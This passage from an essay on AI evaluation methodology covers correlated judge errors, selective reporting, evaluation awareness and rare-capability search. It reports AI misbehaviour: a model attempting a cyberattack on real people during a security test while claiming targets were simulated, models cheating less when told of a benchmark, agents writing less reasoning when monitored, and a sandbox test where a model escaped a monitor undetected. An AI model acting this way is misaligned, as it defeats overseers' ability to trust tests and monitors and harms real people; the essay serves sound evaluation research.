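| Do the right sums | Does the benchmark measure what the decision depends on? |
| Explore the whole space of assumptions | Did the evaluator vary the settings together? |

The rule about uncertainty applies to both overstating and understating it. A company might overstate the uncertainty about a product's harms to delay regulation. The developer in the example understated uncertainty by narrowing the range of prompts to make a good score look secure.

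An audit has no formula or pass mark, so two auditors can disagree, and a developer could fill in the checklist as a formality. The audit's value depends on who does it. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* suggests that journals and government agencies could ask for proof of uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and for an account of the model's purpose, funding and assumptions. Scholbeck and colleagues mention that the European Union already requires sensitivity analysis for policy assessments. The 2019 review of published analyses showed that asking for an analysis does not guarantee a good one.

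Publishing the ranges before the runs would make selective reporting harder. If the developer committed to three randomly chosen templates out of the ten before knowing their scores, the variance between them would average about 17 instead of the 0.2 in the flattering selection. But the developer could test all ten privately and then publish a convenient range. It would be safer for an outside evaluator to draw the templates from an agreed pool after the developer has fixed the model and the scaffold. The pool would still need to stay partly secret, or developers could train their models on it.

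Releasing every score with its configuration also helps, because critics can then reweight the runs themselves.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Climate research groups often reuse parts of each other's simulators. Two simulators that use the same cloud code share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently built simulators. An error common to all simulators doesn't change the spread between them, so the Hawkins and Sutton method would not detect it.

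AI judges may have the same problem, because developers train models on overlapping text and sometimes on the output of other models. Let each judge's error have a variance of σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The average of M judges then has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

If each judge's error variance σ² is 16 and the errors are independent, averaging nine judges reduces the variance to 1.8. If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.5, averaging nine reduces it only to 8.9, as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and no number of judges can bring it below 8.

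The evaluator would not notice this from the judges' scores. The shared half of the judges' errors shifts all their scores by the same amount, so the expected variance between judges is only 8. Dividing 8 by nine gives an apparent error variance of 0.9, a tenth of the true figure.

Judges from different companies may not be independent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a security evaluation. In reconstructions of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Models from other providers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The models were acting as agents, so this is only indirect evidence about judges, but it shows that models from different developers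 can reason badly in the same way.

Benchmarks can share errors too. If one model helped write the questions for five benchmarks, a second model trained on the first model's output might do well on all five because the style is familiar. The five scores would then agree, but they would not be independent evidence.

Evaluators can estimate shared error wherever they have a standard that does not depend on a language model, such as a program that runs the submitted code or a sample of human ratings. They can calculate each judge's errors against that standard and measure how strongly the errors correlate. In Messing's Chatbot Arena experiment, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with human votes, so the errors were not entirely shared. The remaining disagreement could come from shared errors, the voters' own inconsistency or both, and human raters can have common biases as well.

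### Models that recognise a test

A river simulator produces the same output whether a hydrologist is testing it or using it to plan a dam. But the instructions and files in an evaluation can reveal to a language model that it is being tested, so its output may differ from what it would produce in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release and reported recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of the episodes in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings.

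Other tests give lower figures, partly because they count different things. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology) cites a figure of about 29% of transcripts for Mythos Preview, an earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made.

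cheema separates awareness from invariance. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway causes no difficulty for an evaluator. The complaint is that Anthropic measured how often awareness occurred and gave little indication of how much it changed behaviour, or in which direction.

An informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers a single environment,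 and the added line might work as a hint to behave well, regardless of what the model infers about being tested.

To include this in the equation for a score, let Z be 1 when the model treats the situation as a test and 0 when it doesn't:

Y = f(X₁, …, Xₖ, Z) + ε

Let Z be 1 when a model suspects it is being tested and 0 when it does not. If Z is nearly always 1 in an evaluation, the evaluation estimates the scores and sensitivity indices for Z = 1, while customers may mostly get the behaviour for Z = 0. Both the average score and the indices can differ between the two. For example, a prompt that demands success by any means might have no effect on a model that suspects a test and a large effect on one that does not. The usual assumption that test and deployment follow the same function holds only if Z has no effect, or if Z takes each value as often in the test as in deployment.

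Evaluators can try to vary Z like any other setting, as peralice did, but removing every cue is much harder than adding one. Suppose that in 96% of 200 episodes, a model considers that it may be in a test. That leaves only eight episodes for estimating how it behaves without that suspicion. If it behaves well in all eight, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its rate of bad behaviour in such episodes is below 31%. Those eight episodes may also be unusual in other ways.

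Reading the transcripts may not identify the right episodes either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A transcript that does not mention testing is therefore weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test.

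Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

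The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release is still necessary but cannot be the main means of control, and calls for staged deployment and live monitoring. Monitoring provides data on behaviour in real use, but models can react to it too. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

### The best configuration and the typical one

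Someone assessing whether a model could help build a weapon needs to know what a skilled, persistent user could get from it. According to the Princeton researchers, the NIST draft recognises that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The average over typical configurations can be far from either extreme. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing capabilities, so tests with a plain scaffold may understate what a model can do.

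One of AISI's sandbox tests shows how different the two questions are. The researchers told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the episodes in which it tried. It refused to try in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% overall. The 16% figure describes what the model did when asked, while the 45% figure is closer to what it could do for someone who had bypassed its refusals.

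Variance can be almost useless for finding a capability that appears in very few configurations. Suppose a model scores 10% in 999 of 1,000 configurations and 90% in the other one. The variance between configurations is 6.4 squared percentage points, which is less than the variance of 9 from replicate noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. A random sample of 59 configurations has a 94% chance of missing the exceptional one.

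Some risk evaluations report the best result alongside typical ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a biological risk exercise in which people worked on difficult scenarios with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours available without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. A small group can easily miss a rare technique. If one participant in 50 would discover it, a group of 16 would miss it 72% of the time.

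Reliability engineers have several methods for rare and extreme outcomes:

- **Monte Carlo filtering** separates random runs whose output falls in a region of interest, such as scores above a danger threshold, and compares their settings with those of the other runs. It works with categories such as scaffolds, but needs enough runs in the region.
- **Subset simulation** is a form of the sequential Monte Carlo method that Derennes and colleagues used, so it also needs a graded score. If a tenth of the runs pass each of four successive cutoffs, the final region has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.
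- **The first-order reliability method** finds the most probable combination of inputs at which failure begins and estimates the failure probability from its distance to the average. It requires numerical inputs and a fairly smooth boundary, so it suits token budgets better than prompts.
- **Extreme value theory** fits a curve to the highest observed results and extrapolates. The extrapolation fails if a new tool makes possible something that no earlier run could do.

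These methods estimate how often extreme results occur under a stated distribution, but a determined user will search for those results, and an evaluator has to optimise the configuration to imitate that. Sensitivity analysis can suggest which settings to search first. However, if the sample doesn't include an exceptional configuration, the analysis won't show how important the settings that produce it are.

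Noise inflates the highest score in a search over configurations. If 50 configurations are equally good and each run has a noise standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will exceed their true score by an average of 6.7 points. The evaluator should therefore rerun the top-scoring configuration on fresh items. The new result estimates what that configuration can achieve, but the model's maximum capability may be higher, because a search cannot rule out a better, untried configuration.
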